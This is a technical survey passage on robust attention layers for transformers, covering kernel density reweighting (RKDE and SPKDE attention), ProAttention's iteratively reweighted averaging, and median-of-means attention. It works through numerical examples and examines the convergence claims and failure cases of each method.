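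The mean of a bump centred on $v_j$ is $v_j$, so the integral over $v$ just puts $v_j$ in place of each value bump. What remains is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which dates from 1964:

$$\hat f(q) = \frac{\sum_j v_j\,K(q-k_j)}{\sum_j K(q-k_j)}.$$

If all keys have the same length, expanding the squared distance turns this into softmax attention, as it did for the Welsch weight, and the usual scaling corresponds to $\sigma^2 = \sqrt D$. This result is now standard. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) derives it for keys and queries of length one, and *Local Linear Attention* (2025) uses it to classify softmax attention as a non-parametric regression, which works directly from the stored data instead of fitting a fixed formula.

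The equality is pure algebra, but to interpret it as regression, Han and colleagues assume that the keys are independent draws from one distribution. Neighbouring words in a sentence clearly don't meet this assumption. The derivation therefore suggests where to put a robust estimator, but doesn't guarantee that the estimator will behave as it does on independent data.

### Keys as points in a feature space

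In *Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, Kim and Scott (2011) showed that making a density robust is the same problem as making an average robust, but in another space. RKDE attention uses their estimator.

Each bump can be treated as a single point. The key $k_j$ becomes $\Phi_j$, the whole function $K(\cdot - k_j)$, in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (feature space for short), which has lengths, angles and averages like ordinary space. The dot product of two bumps equals the kernel between their centres, $\langle\Phi_i,\Phi_j\rangle = K(k_i-k_j)$, so nearby keys map to almost the same point and distant keys map to nearly perpendicular vectors.

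The kernel density estimate is the plain average of the points $\Phi_j$. It is therefore a least-squares fit, and the remedy for least squares carries over. Kim and Scott replace the square with a robust loss:

$$\hat p_{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_p \sum_j \rho\big(\lVert \Phi_j - p\rVert\big) = \sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_j, \qquad \omega_j \propto \frac{\rho'(d_j)}{d_j}, \qquad d_j = \lVert\Phi_j-\hat p_{\text{robust}}\rVert.$$

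The solution is again an average of bumps, now with density weights $\omega_j$ that are non-negative and add up to one. The definition is circular in the familiar way, and IRLS resolves it. No program has to store the bumps themselves, because multiplying out the squared distance leaves only kernel values:

$$d_j^2 = K(0) - 2\sum_m \omega_m K(k_m-k_j) + \sum_{m,n}\omega_m\omega_n K(k_m-k_n).$$

Each round of this kernelised IRLS starts from a set of density weights and uses the formula to compute the $N$ distances $d_j$. The new weights are the values $\rho'(d_j)/d_j$, each divided by their sum. RKDE attention normally runs only one round.

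Of the three terms, only the sum in the middle varies between keys. It is the current density estimate at $k_j$ and enters with a minus sign, so keys in sparse regions have the largest distances.

Kim and Scott prove that the total loss falls with every round, provided that $\rho'(r)/r$ never rises with distance and stays finite at zero. With Huber's loss and at least three distinct keys, the rounds converge to the one best solution. The theorem does not cover absolute loss or MCP, because their weights are infinite at zero. For Hampel's loss, it guarantees that the total falls but not that the rounds reach a single best solution, since the loss is not convex. The feature space also requires a suitable kernel, which rules out kernels that drop to exactly zero at a finite distance. Santos and colleagues show that several sparse forms of attention, which give most tokens zero weight, correspond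 to such kernels, so Kim and Scott's construction does not extend to them as it stands.

Han and colleagues run the procedure twice. Keys alone give the marginal weights, and keys joined end to end with their values give the joint weights. The layer's output is

$$\hat h_i = \frac{\sum_j v_j\,\omega_j^{\text{joint}}\,K(q_i-k_j)}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{marginal}}\,K(q_i-k_j)}.$$

### Scaling and projecting

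SPKDE attention uses the same output formula but finds its weights without a robust loss. The estimator comes from Vandermeulen and Scott (2014), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation by Scaling and Projection in Hilbert Space*, who start from an explicit picture of contamination. A share $\varepsilon$ of the data comes from a contaminating density and the rest from the target, so the observed density is $(1-\varepsilon)f_{\text{target}} + \varepsilon f_{\text{cont}}$. Multiplying it by $\beta = 1/(1-\varepsilon)$ restores the target to full size and leaves the contamination on top:

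$$\beta f_{\text{observed}} = f_{\text{target}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,f_{\text{cont}}.$$

If the contamination is spread evenly, it raises the whole curve by a constant. Subtracting a constant and setting any negative values to zero then recovers the target exactly.

Doing this to a density in many dimensions would require an integral that takes too much computation. Vandermeulen and Scott instead look for the weighted average of bumps closest to the scaled estimate. The scaled estimate has total weight $\beta > 1$, but the weighted average must have total weight one, so some weight must be removed. Squared error penalizes one large gap more than several small ones, so the closest weighted average spreads the loss evenly. Sparse regions can therefore lose all their density, while crowded regions lose only a small fraction of theirs.

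In terms of the weights, the problem is to minimise

$$\omega^\top G\,\omega - 2\,b^\top\omega, \qquad G_{ij} = K(k_i-k_j), \qquad b = \tfrac{\beta}{N}\,G\mathbf 1,$$

over non-negative weights that add up to one, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is a quadratic program, a standard problem type, and it is convex, so a solver can find the global minimum. The user chooses $\beta$ instead of a loss and a threshold.

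Vandermeulen and Scott measure closeness by the ordinary squared difference between two functions (the $L^2$ norm), whereas Han and colleagues' formula uses distance in the feature space. For Gaussian bumps, the change amounts to using a kernel $\sqrt2$ times narrower in $G$. The theorem that SPKDE recovers the target in large samples is about the $L^2$ version, though the change seems harmless.

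### Five keys on a line

This example has four keys at 0 and one at 3, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. The kernel value between the two positions is $e^{-4.5} = 0.0111$. Each key starts with a density weight of 0.2. The following is one round of the RKDE update under Huber's loss with $a = 0.4$, the threshold Han and colleagues use for text.

| Key | Density estimate at the key | Distance $d_j$ | $\rho'(d_j)/d_j$ | New density weight |
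|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four at 0 | 0.802 | 0.281 | 1 | 0.230 |
| The one at 3 | 0.209 | 1.125 | 0.356 | 0.082 |

The last term of the distance formula is 0.684 here, so the outlier's squared distance is $1 - 2(0.209) + 0.684 = 1.266$. The outlier's density weight falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and further rounds would only lower it to 0.07.

SPKDE with $\beta = 1.4$ gets to the same place by subtraction. Scaling turns the two positions' shares of 0.8 and 0.2 into 1.12 and 0.28, an excess of 0.4. Each position gives up half of it, leaving 0.92 and 0.08. For any $\beta$ up to $5/3$ the outlier keeps $(1 - 0.6\beta)/2$, which reaches zero at $\beta = 5/3$. (Because four keys coincide, the program fixes only their total weight, and an equal split gives each 0.23.)

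The true share of outliers is 20%, so the rule $\beta = 1/(1-\varepsilon)$ gives 1.25. This leaves the outlier with a weight of 0.125, more than half its original weight. Removing it completely takes a $\beta$ that corresponds to 40% contamination, because the rule was derived for evenly spread contamination rather than a single spike.

The layer multiplies each key's density weight by the kernel between the query and that key. The next table gives the outlier's share of the final average for three queries, using the same density weights in the numerator and denominator.

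| Density weights | Outlier's density weight | Query at 3 | Query at 1.5 | Query at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (ordinary attention) | 0.200 | 95.7% | 20.0% | 0.28% |
| Huber, $a=0.4$ | 0.082 | 88.9% | 8.2% | 0.10% |
| Hampel, thresholds 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.016 | 60.0% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| SPKDE, $\beta=1.25$ | 0.125 | 92.8% | 12.5% | 0.16% |
| SPKDE, $\beta=1.4$ | 0.080 | 88.7% | 8.0% | 0.10% |
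| SPKDE, $\beta=5/3$ | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reweighting doesn't help a query at 0, because the outlier already had negligible weight there. With Huber's loss, a query at 3 still gets almost nine tenths of its average from the outlier. The cut in the outlier's density weight carries over fully to its share of the average only for a query somewhere between the two positions.

This happens because the kernel gives the outlier 90 times the weight of each other key when the query coincides with it, and the density weight reduces that ratio by a factor of less than 3. For the outlier to make up less than half of the average, its density weight would have to be about 1/22 of every other key's.

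The weak effect is useful when the outlier is a name relevant to the query, but harmful when it is a corrupted token whose key an attacker has moved towards the query. Full rejection at $\beta = 5/3$ removes both. The density weight cannot distinguish the two cases because it is computed without the query.

Racioppo argues that a token may be reliable for one query and unreliable for another, and therefore gives each query–token pair its own robust weight. Han and colleagues store their density weights as a matrix with an entry for each pair of positions, but their update formula has one weight per key. Pairs need separate entries in a language model because a mask hides later tokens, so each position estimates the density from a different set of keys.

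### What an outlier is in feature space

With a Gaussian kernel, every key has the same length in feature space, because the squared length of $\Phi_j$ is $\langle\Phi_j,\Phi_j\rangle = K(0)$. Kim and Scott point this out for all kernels that depend only on distance. An outlier in feature space therefore differs from other points only in direction. Han and colleagues motivate the method with an outlier that is far longer than all the other points, so that its squared error dominates the sum, but this cannot happen with a Gaussian kernel.

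The method still works, since none of its formulas depends on the mistaken picture, but the correction changes how robust the method can be. All the points lie on a sphere of radius 1, so no point can be further than $\sqrt2$ from any weighted average of them, and distances level off as a key becomes more extreme. If the fifth key moves from 3 to a million, its distance rises only from 1.125 to 1.131 and its density weight falls only from 0.0816 to 0.0812.

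Under Huber's loss, this means that a key's factor $\rho'(d)/d$ is at least $a/\sqrt2$, which is 0.28 for $a = 0.4$, while a typical key has a factor of 1. Multiplying an attention weight by 0.28 before renormalising is the same as subtracting 1.26 from the token's score. In the earlier example with vectors of length 8 and $D = 64$, scores run from −8 to 8, so an attacker can cancel the largest penalty Huber's loss can impose by raising a score by a modest amount. Hampel's loss has no such minimum, and in the five-key example a second round would remove the outlier altogether.

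SPKDE is even less sensitive to distance. In the example, the kernel value drops out of the solution, so the fifth key gets a weight of 0.08 whether it lies at 3, 300 or 0.1. Huber's loss leaves the weight of a key at 0.1 unchanged. The SPKDE result is harmless for density estimation, because two bumps 0.1 apart are nearly identical. In attention, however, each key carries its own value, so the token at 0.1 loses most of its weight for no good reason. The weight is exactly independent of distance only because the example has just two positions, but in general a good density estimate can still put weight on the wrong tokens.

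The saturation also makes the ordinary density estimate less sensitive to outliers than an average. One bad key among $N$ adds one bump of height $1/N$, wherever it lies. Kim and Scott note that density estimators have bounded influence functions even without a robust loss, so they compare estimators by how small the influence is.

In attention, a bad value can shift the output without limit, even when its influence on the density is bounded. If the tokens for the earlier five values 1, 1.2, 0.8, 1 and 10 have identical keys, and the 10 is replaced with a million, the ordinary output is 200,000.8. The joint weights do depend on the outlying value, but under Huber's loss with $a = 0.4$ the floor leaves its token with about 8% of the average, so the output is about 82,000. Applying Huber's loss to the values gave 1.25. Real networks don't produce values of a million, but the output still grows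 in proportion to the bad value.

### Two sets of weights in one fraction

The table for the five keys used one set of density weights throughout. The actual layer uses joint weights above the line and marginal weights below it, and then the shares no longer have to add up to one. The output is a weighted average of the values multiplied by

$$s = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{joint}} K(q-k_j)}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{marginal}} K(q-k_j)}.$$

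In an extreme case, the five keys stay the same, the four tokens at 0 have the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the token at 3 has the value 50. The marginal weights are those in the table for the Huber update, with 0.08 for the outlier. But the values are so far apart that all five key–value pairs are equally isolated, so their joint weights stay at 0.2 each. For a query at 3, ordinary attention gives 48.9 and robust attention with marginal weights throughout gives 47.2. Mixing marginal and joint weights gives an $s$ of 2.27 and an output of 111, more than twice the largest input value.

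Here the robust layer amplifies the token it was meant to suppress, because the token is down-weighted only in the denominator. The example is artificial, and a network trained with this layer can adjust to outputs of an unusual size. Still, an average always stays within the range of its values, and RKDE and SPKDE attention lose that guarantee. Using the joint weights in both the numerator and the denominator would restore it, but would depart from the derivation, in which the two densities are estimated separately.

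### Kernels that are too wide or too narrow

Density weights are useful only if some keys have close neighbours and others have none, which depends on the bandwidth. Kim and Scott set the bandwidth to the median distance from a data point to its nearest neighbour. RKDE attention can't choose its bandwidth from the data, because matching softmax requires $\sigma^2 = \sqrt D$.

Consider keys of length one with $D = 64$, so that $\sigma^2 = 8$. Two keys pointing in opposite directions are 2 apart, and the kernel between them is still 0.78. All the bumps then nearly coincide. Even a key pointing directly away from all the others gets a Huber factor of about 0.6, and a perpendicular one gets about 0.83. (Softmax would be almost as indifferent, which is why a model with such short vectors needs an extra scaling factor.)

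Keys of length 8 can cause the opposite problem. The kernel between perpendicular keys is 0.0003, so if the keys point in many different directions, each key adds almost nothing to the estimated density at the others. All distances are then nearly equal, all density weights are about $1/N$, and RKDE attention reduces to ordinary attention. Vandermeulen and Scott cite a related result from their earlier work, in which the bandwidth shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, the reweighting loses its effect, and one version of the robust estimator converges to the contaminated density.

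Keys are more likely to be isolated in high dimensions. *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2025) trains a transformer to estimate densities from samples because kernel estimates lose accuracy quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Kim and Scott compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 dimensions to 8 before estimating their density. Han and colleagues' language models have keys of dimension 128 and contexts of 256 tokens, and the joint density has twice as many dimensions as the marginal one. It would help to know how the density weights are distributed in a trained model, because if most of them are close to $1/N$, the gains reported for these models must come largely from something other than the reweighting.

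### What the contamination has to look like

Vandermeulen and Scott prove that, without labels, no procedure can always recover a target that can be any density, even if the contamination is known to be one of two known densities, $g$ and $g'$. A target that contains some $g$, contaminated with $g'$, can produce exactly the same data as a target that contains some $g'$, contaminated with $g$. The earlier example of the bird pasted into the sky posed the same problem for a single image.

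Kim and Scott informally assume that the contamination overlaps little with the good data, is spread out, and makes up less than half of the sample. SPKDE's recovery theorem is more demanding, requiring the contamination to have constant density wherever the target has any density and no higher density anywhere else. Vandermeulen and Scott show that their transformation fails for every pair of densities that violates this condition.

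Both estimators did reasonably well on real data that broke the rule. In the experiments, the target was one class of a labelled dataset, and the contamination was points from another. Across 15 datasets, Kim and Scott found that the robust estimate, with Hampel's loss, was closer to the target than the ordinary one once contamination reached about 20% of the sample. On clean data the ordinary estimate tended to be better, though the difference was just short of significance. Vandermeulen and Scott, using 12 datasets and $\beta = 2$, found that SPKDE put less density in the wrong places than the ordinary estimate at every level of contamination, including none. Kim and Scott's estimator was slightly better than SPKDE on that measure, but it more often missed regions where the target had density.

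For attention, missing part of the target density is a more worrying error than placing density in the wrong places, because the missed region may hold rare, informative tokens. Vandermeulen and Scott note that Hampel's loss very aggressively suppresses the weights of points in the tails. They expected this to keep density out of the wrong places, but it may also make the estimator miss sparse parts of the target. If so, SPKDE or a milder loss would be better for texts with few redundant words.

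The assumption that contamination is spread out looks weakest for text. If two of the five keys, rather than one, are at 3, a Huber step lowers their combined density weight only from 40% to 31%, and SPKDE with $\beta = 1.4$ lowers it to 36%. If three of the five are at 3, both methods reduce the weight of the two good keys. The word-swap attack in Han and colleagues' experiments replaces selected keywords with the generic token "AAA". Several replacements in one passage repeat the same token, and the resulting keys form a cluster unless context makes them different enough.

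Han and colleagues acknowledge that the contamination model behind both methods may not suit discrete data such as words. Partly for that reason, they offer median-of-means attention, which makes weaker assumptions about the outliers.

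## Reweighting values by their distance from the attention output

Density weights shrink an extreme value's share of the average, but they don't limit how far that value can shift the output. ProAttention applies the robust loss to the values themselves. It computes the ordinary attention output, measures each value's distance from it, and then averages the values again, giving distant ones less weight. Hou and colleagues designed it to replace the attention layers of a trained model. The layer has no learned parameters, so the model needs no further training.

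### The algorithm

The layer receives the values $v_j$ and the attention weights $a_{ij}$, where $i$ is the token that asks and $j$ the token it attends to. It starts from the ordinary output, $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. With the MCP loss, one round has four steps:

1. Measure the distance from each value to the query's current output: $d_{ij} = \lVert v_j - z_i\rVert$.
2. Turn each distance into a robust weight: $w_{ij} = \max(1/d_{ij} - 1/\gamma,\ 0)$.
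3. Multiply by the attention weights and rescale, so that each query's shares add up to one: $p_{ij} = a_{ij}w_{ij}\big/\sum_m a_{im}w_{im}$.
4. Average the values with the new shares: $z_i = \sum_j p_{ij}v_j$.

Each step takes one line of PyTorch, and the default is three rounds. Every round starts from the original attention weights $a_{ij}$ rather than the previous round's shares $p_{ij}$, so a token that was far from a bad early estimate can regain its weight once the estimate improves. Because each query has its own output, a token can be an outlier for one query but not for another.

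### What each penalty does to near and far tokens

Only step 2 depends on the choice of loss. The table gives the robust weight at several distances for $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 4$. Step 3 rescales the weights, so only the ratios within a row matter.

| Distance from the output | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Huber | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
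| MCP | 9.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Huber-MCP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |

Huber's loss gives the same weights as the absolute loss (times $\delta$), except that it caps them at 1 for tokens within $\delta$ of the output. Huber-MCP, a penalty that Hou and colleagues add, does the same to MCP:

$$w(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & r < \delta \\ \dfrac{\delta}{\gamma-\delta}\left(\dfrac{\gamma}{r}-1\right) & \delta \le r < \gamma \\ 0 & r \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

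This is Hampel's loss with $a = b = \delta$ and $c = \gamma$, which removes its flat middle stretch and gives exactly these weights.

The cap matters most on clean inputs. For example, if three uncorrupted tokens have equal attention weights and the values 0, 0 and 3, the ordinary output is 1. Huber and Huber-MCP with $\delta = 2$ leave it unchanged because no value is more than 2 away from it. One round under absolute loss moves the output to 0.6, one round under MCP with $\gamma = 4$ moves it to 0.43, and further rounds move both towards 0. The later layers of a trained model were trained on the ordinary average, so these shifted outputs differ from their training inputs. Hou and colleagues found that absolute loss and MCP reduced the accuracy of the language model LLaMA too much. They attribute this to the shape of the two losses at small distances and propose Huber-MCP to correct it.

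The weights for absolute loss and MCP also need a cap at distance zero, which language models reach routinely. The mask hides later tokens, so the first token of a text can attend only to itself and its output equals its own value. The published pseudocode doesn't guard against this. The usual guard replaces every distance below some small $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$. Peng, Kümmerle and Vidal (2023), in *On the Convergence of IRLS and Its Variants in Outlier-Robust Estimation*, show that this amounts to exact IRLS on a slightly different loss that is quadratic within $\epsilon$. For absolute loss, the modified loss is the Huber loss with threshold $\epsilon$, up to a constant factor.

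### Why no round raises the loss

Hou and colleagues call the procedure Newton-IRLS. For one query, they prove that no round raises the loss $\mathcal L(z) = \sum_j a_j\,\rho(\lVert v_j - z\rVert)$. The proof treats the penalty as a function of the squared distance $s$, written $\phi(s) = \rho(\sqrt s)$. If $\phi$ is concave, its graph lies on or below every tangent line, so for any $s_0 > 0$

$$\phi(s) \le \phi(s_0) + \phi'(s_0)(s - s_0), \qquad \phi'(s_0) = \frac{\rho'(\sqrt{s_0})}{2\sqrt{s_0}}.$$

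The slope is half the robust weight at distance $\sqrt{s_0}$. Now let $s$ be the squared distance from $v_j$ to an arbitrary point $z$, and $s_0$ the squared distance from $v_j$ to the current estimate $z^{(k)}$. Multiplying by $a_j$ and adding over the tokens gives

$$\mathcal L(z) \le \hat{\mathcal L}(z) = \frac12\sum_j a_j w_j \lVert v_j - z\rVert^2 + C,$$

where $w_j$ is the robust weight at the current estimate and $C$ does not depend on $z$. The two sides are equal at $z = z^{(k)}$. So $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is a bowl that touches the loss at the current estimate and is nowhere below it.

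Newton's method finds the bottom of a quadratic bowl in one step, by dividing the slope by the curvature. Write $S = \sum_j a_j w_j$. The slope of the bowl at $z^{(k)}$ is $\sum_j a_j w_j (z^{(k)} - v_j)$, and its curvature is $S$ in every direction, so there is no matrix to invert:

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} - \frac1S\sum_j a_j w_j\,(z^{(k)} - v_j) = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}.$$

The terms in $z^{(k)}$ cancel, and what remains is the reweighted average of step 4. The guarantee follows in one line:

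$$\mathcal L(z^{(k+1)}) \le \hat{\mathcal L}(z^{(k+1)}) \le \hat{\mathcal L}(z^{(k)}) = \mathcal L(z^{(k)}).$$

The bowl also shows that the loss must fall by at least $\tfrac{S}{2}\lVert z^{(k+1)} - z^{(k)}\rVert^2$. In the five-value example with equal weights, MCP and $\gamma = 4$, the first round moves the estimate from 2.8 to 1.02. The unweighted total loss must therefore fall by at least 1.96, and it actually falls by 5.14, from 7.57 to 2.43.

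The paper's condition that $\phi$ be non-convex is too weak, as a counterexample shows. A penalty equal to $r^4$ up to $r = 2$ and 16 beyond is non-convex in the squared distance but not concave. If the value 0 has attention weight 0.9 and the value 1 has 0.1, the ordinary output is 0.1. The weight $\rho'(r)/r = 4r^2$ rises with distance. Reweighting therefore gives the value 1 90% of the total weight, which moves the output to 0.9 and raises the loss from 0.066 to 0.59.

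The paper's own penalties all pass the stricter test (Huber-MCP only if $\delta < \gamma$), because the slope of $\phi$ is half the robust weight and none of their weights rises with distance. The exception is at distance zero, where $\phi$ has a vertical tangent for absolute loss and MCP, so the bowl does not exist. The same reasoning applies outside attention. Aftab and Hartley (2015), in *Convergence of Iteratively Re-Weighted Least Squares to Robust M-Estimators*, had already proved an exact condition for IRLS to lower the loss and found that most common robust losses meet it.

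### How fast the rounds converge

Hou and colleagues overstate their algorithm's speed when they claim that it has the quadratic convergence of Newton's method, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each round. Newton's method exactly minimizes the quadratic approximation used in each round, but the approximation changes in the next round. Since the approximation and the true loss have the same slope at the current estimate, the update is also plain gradient descent on the true loss with step size $1/S$.

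In the five-value example under Huber's loss with $\delta = 1$, the estimate settles at 1.25, and close to that point each round divides the remaining error by 36. This convergence is fast but still linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. *RoPoLL* (2026), which uses the absolute loss to pool the verdicts of several language models, also cites a linear rate for that loss, provided that the points do not all lie on one line. Peng and colleagues prove faster rates for a variant of IRLS, but only in regression with random data and for losses that grow more slowly than the absolute loss.

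### When one token holds most of the attention

Reweighting can lower the loss while moving the output further from what it would have been without the corrupted token. In the earlier case, the corrupted value of 10 has an attention weight of 0.6 and the four good values have 0.1 each, so the ordinary output is 6.4. The good values lie 5.4, 5.2, 5.6 and 5.4 away from it, and the corrupted one lies only 3.6 away. MCP with $\gamma = 4$ gives all four good tokens zero weight, which leaves only the corrupted token and makes the output 10. Measured from the good values' centre at 1, the robust layer has increased the error from 5.4 to 9.

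Here the search found the global minimum, which is at 10. The attention-weighted loss is 0.80 there, compared with 1.24 at 1 and 1.99 at the start, so a better optimiser would also return 10. In other cases the search stops at the wrong minimum, as in the earlier example that started at 10. Peng and colleagues remark that for non-convex problems, convergence to a stationary point, where the loss is locally flat, is perhaps the best possible guarantee.

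In the next table, the corrupted token's attention weight varies, and the four good tokens share the rest equally. The Huber column gives the final estimate with $\delta = 1$, and the MCP column gives the result of one round with $\gamma = 4$.

| Attention weight of the value 10 | Ordinary output | Huber | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | every weight is zero |
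| 0.6 | 6.4 | 9.33 | 10 |

Both losses remove most of the outlier's effect at weights up to 0.4, but increase it at 0.6. As the weight grows, the ordinary output moves smoothly from one end of the range to the other, whereas the robust output is close to a majority vote weighted by attention. The same happens when the 10 is the one informative token, such as a name that answers the question. ProAttention moves the output closer to that token if it receives 0.6 of the query's attention, but removes almost all of its influence if it receives 0.4.

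*Weight for Robustness* (2025), a paper on training across unreliable machines, analyses the same objective under absolute loss. The minimiser is the weighted geometric median, which extends the median to vectors. The paper gives its error constant as $\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the bad points' share of the total weight. The constant is 1.27 at a share of 10%, 9 at 40% and 650 at 49%, so the protection weakens greatly well before the bad tokens reach a majority.

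Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a corrupted token in the example needs an advantage of only $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ over each of the others to get a weight of 0.6. Among 256 tokens whose scores are otherwise equal, an advantage of 5.5 gives it about half the attention. Both advantages are possible in the earlier example with vectors of length 8, where scores ranged from −8 to 8. ProAttention doesn't prevent this, because it never changes $a_{ij}$. If a corrupted token's key gives it a large attention weight, the only remaining defence is the test on its value, which compares that value with an output the token already dominates.

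Hou and colleagues simulated only cases where outliers held a minority of the weight. They drew clean points around $(0,0)$ and outliers around $(8,8)$, weighted every point equally, and estimated the centre with outliers making up 15% or 45% of the sample. Least squares missed by a wide margin, absolute loss did better, and MCP did best.

A different starting point would change the outcome of the failure case. *Concentration study of M-estimators using the influence function* (2021) starts the same kind of reweighting at the median of each coordinate. With every token counted equally, that median is 1, and MCP with capped weights would stay there and reject the 10. However, this starting point ignores the query, so if the attention weight of 0.6 on the 10 was correct, the layer would discard the correct answer.

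### When every value lies beyond the threshold

When the corrupted token's attention weight is 0.5, the ordinary output of 5.5 lies between the good values and the corrupted one, more than 4 away from all five values. In this example, MCP gives every token zero weight when the corrupted token's attention weight is between about 0.47 and 0.56. The curvature $S$ is then zero, so the Newton step is undefined.

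The next step depends on how the code rescales the weights. The published pseudocode uses a PyTorch function that by default sets a tiny positive minimum for the total, so the result is a vector of zeros instead of an error. The following round then measures distances from zero. In the earlier example with a fifth value of 30, the output becomes 0, which puts the four good values back within range, and the next round gives 0.97. This is a good answer only because those four values happen to be near 0. If 10 is added to every value, the output still drops to 0, but all the values are then out of range and it stays at 0.

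An occasional zero output does limited harm because a transformer adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, so the head only fails to contribute for that query. If zero outputs were frequent, the model would lose much of what its attention layers compute.

The risk depends on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, some values usually lie close to the average. In 64 dimensions, if each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, almost every value is about 4 away from the centre, so about half of the good tokens lie beyond a threshold of 4. ProAttention does not correct for this, but *Dynamical Kernel Attention* (2026), a later design that also discounts tokens by their residuals, does. It notes that robust weights taken directly from a likelihood would be nearly all-or-nothing in high dimensions, and it rescales them so that a typical token's weight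 does not depend on the number of dimensions.

One of Hou and colleagues' results is hard to explain on this account. On a textual entailment task, they ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with $\gamma = 0.2$. Its accuracy on unaltered text was 63.3%, slightly above the original model's 62.5%. In BERT, they found that values were on average more than 2 away from the output. If distances in DistilBERT are similar, a threshold of 0.2 would have set nearly every weight to zero, which should have lowered accuracy. Either DistilBERT's distances are much smaller, or the code that produced the result handles zero weights differently from the pseudocode.

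### Testing values or testing keys

RKDE attention and ProAttention both use the weight $\rho'(r)/r$, but they apply it to different distances.

| | RKDE attention | ProAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors it tests | Keys for the denominator, keys joined with values for the numerator | Values |
| What it compares them with | A density estimated from all tokens | The attention output for one query |
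| Weights per token | One, the same for every query | One for each query |
| Effect of attention on the test | None | Sets the starting output and each token's pull |
| Strongest discount under Huber's loss | Limited, because distances level off | Unlimited, because the weight keeps falling as $\delta/r$ |

This example reuses the five keys from the previous section. The four tokens with keys at 0 have the values 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 1, and the token with its key at 3 has the value 10. The RKDE row uses one step of Huber's loss with $a = 0.4$ and, for simplicity, the same key-based weights in the numerator and denominator. The ProAttention row uses one round of MCP with $\gamma = 4$.

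| | Query at 3 | Query at 1.5 | Query at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier's attention weight | 95.7% | 20% | 0.28% |
| Ordinary output | 9.62 | 2.80 | 1.02 |
| RKDE attention | 9.00 | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| ProAttention | 10 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

For the query halfway between the two groups, ProAttention removes nearly all of the error and RKDE attention removes a little over half. Neither method corrects the output when the outlier dominates a query's attention. For the query that coincides with the outlier's key, RKDE attention moves the output slightly in the right direction and ProAttention moves it the wrong way.

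The two tests also miss different tokens. A corrupted token with an unusual key but an ordinary value passes ProAttention's test, but averaging in an ordinary value does no harm. Han and colleagues' method is vulnerable to a token with an ordinary key and an extreme value. When all the keys were identical and the fifth value was a million, its output was about 82,000.

In that case, ProAttention with Huber's loss would eventually converge to 1.25. But it starts from the ordinary attention output of about 200,000, and the default three rounds only bring it down to about 3,900. The main attraction of Huber's loss is that it limits an extreme value's influence. That limit does not hold after a fixed number of rounds, because the output still grows in proportion to the extreme value, even though each round reduces that value's share.

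The dependence on the starting output is specific to ProAttention's choice of reference point. *Dynamical Kernel Attention* also computes a separate robust weight for each query and token, but it measures disagreement with an estimate from before the layer starts averaging. Racioppo's Polar Transformer takes the same approach. In the failure case, if the earlier estimate was near 1, the value of 10 would be about 9 away from it whatever its key, and extra attention could not pull the estimate toward 10 within that layer. The drawback is that a token with correct but surprising information would be just as far away.

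## Other ways to limit one token's influence

RKDE attention and ProAttention turn each token's distance from the others into a weight. Other designs leave tokens out, cap the attention a token receives, clean or rescale the keys, or limit how much one token can change a stored memory. A token affects the output through its key, which sets its attention weight, and through its value, and most of these methods limit only one of the two.

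### Median-of-means attention

The median-of-means principle splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Suppose the values 1, 1.2, 0.8, 1, 10 and 1 form three pairs in that order. The pairs average 1.1, 0.9 and 5.5, so the estimate is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the 10 were a million. The outlier distorts only its own block's average, which has little effect on the median as long as most blocks are clean.

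Han and colleagues apply this to the density of the keys. For each query $q$, the layer draws $B$ random blocks of $S$ tokens and computes the density estimate $\frac1S\sum_{j\in I} K(q-k_j)$ for every block $I$. It keeps the block $I^*$ with the median density and runs ordinary attention on that block alone:

$$\hat h = \frac{\sum_{j\in I^*} v_j\,K(q-k_j)}{\sum_{j\in I^*} K(q-k_j)}.$$

In principle, the numerator needs its own median, taken over the joint density of keys and values. Han and colleagues assume that both medians fall on the same block. This assumption saves computation and keeps the output within the range of the values, which RKDE attention does not guarantee.

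The theorem requires more than twice as many blocks as outliers, with $B > (2+\delta)\,|\mathcal O|$, where $B$ is the number of blocks, $|\mathcal O|$ is the number of outliers, and $\delta$ is a small failure probability. If the blocks don't overlap, each outlier falls in only one, so most blocks contain none.

The guarantee is weak when the condition is barely met. The theorem holds with probability at least $1-\exp(-2\Delta^2B)$, where $\Delta = \frac{1}{2+\delta}-\frac{|\mathcal O|}{B}$. With ten outliers among 256 tokens and $\delta$ close to zero, 21 blocks satisfy the condition, but the guaranteed probability is only about 2%. Raising it to 95% requires 35 blocks of about seven tokens each, and such small blocks give noisy density estimates.

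The error bound also shrinks slowly in high dimensions. For keys with 128 entries and the theorem's smoothness parameter $m$ set to 1, the bound falls as $N^{-1/66}$, so halving it would take $2^{66}$ times as many tokens.

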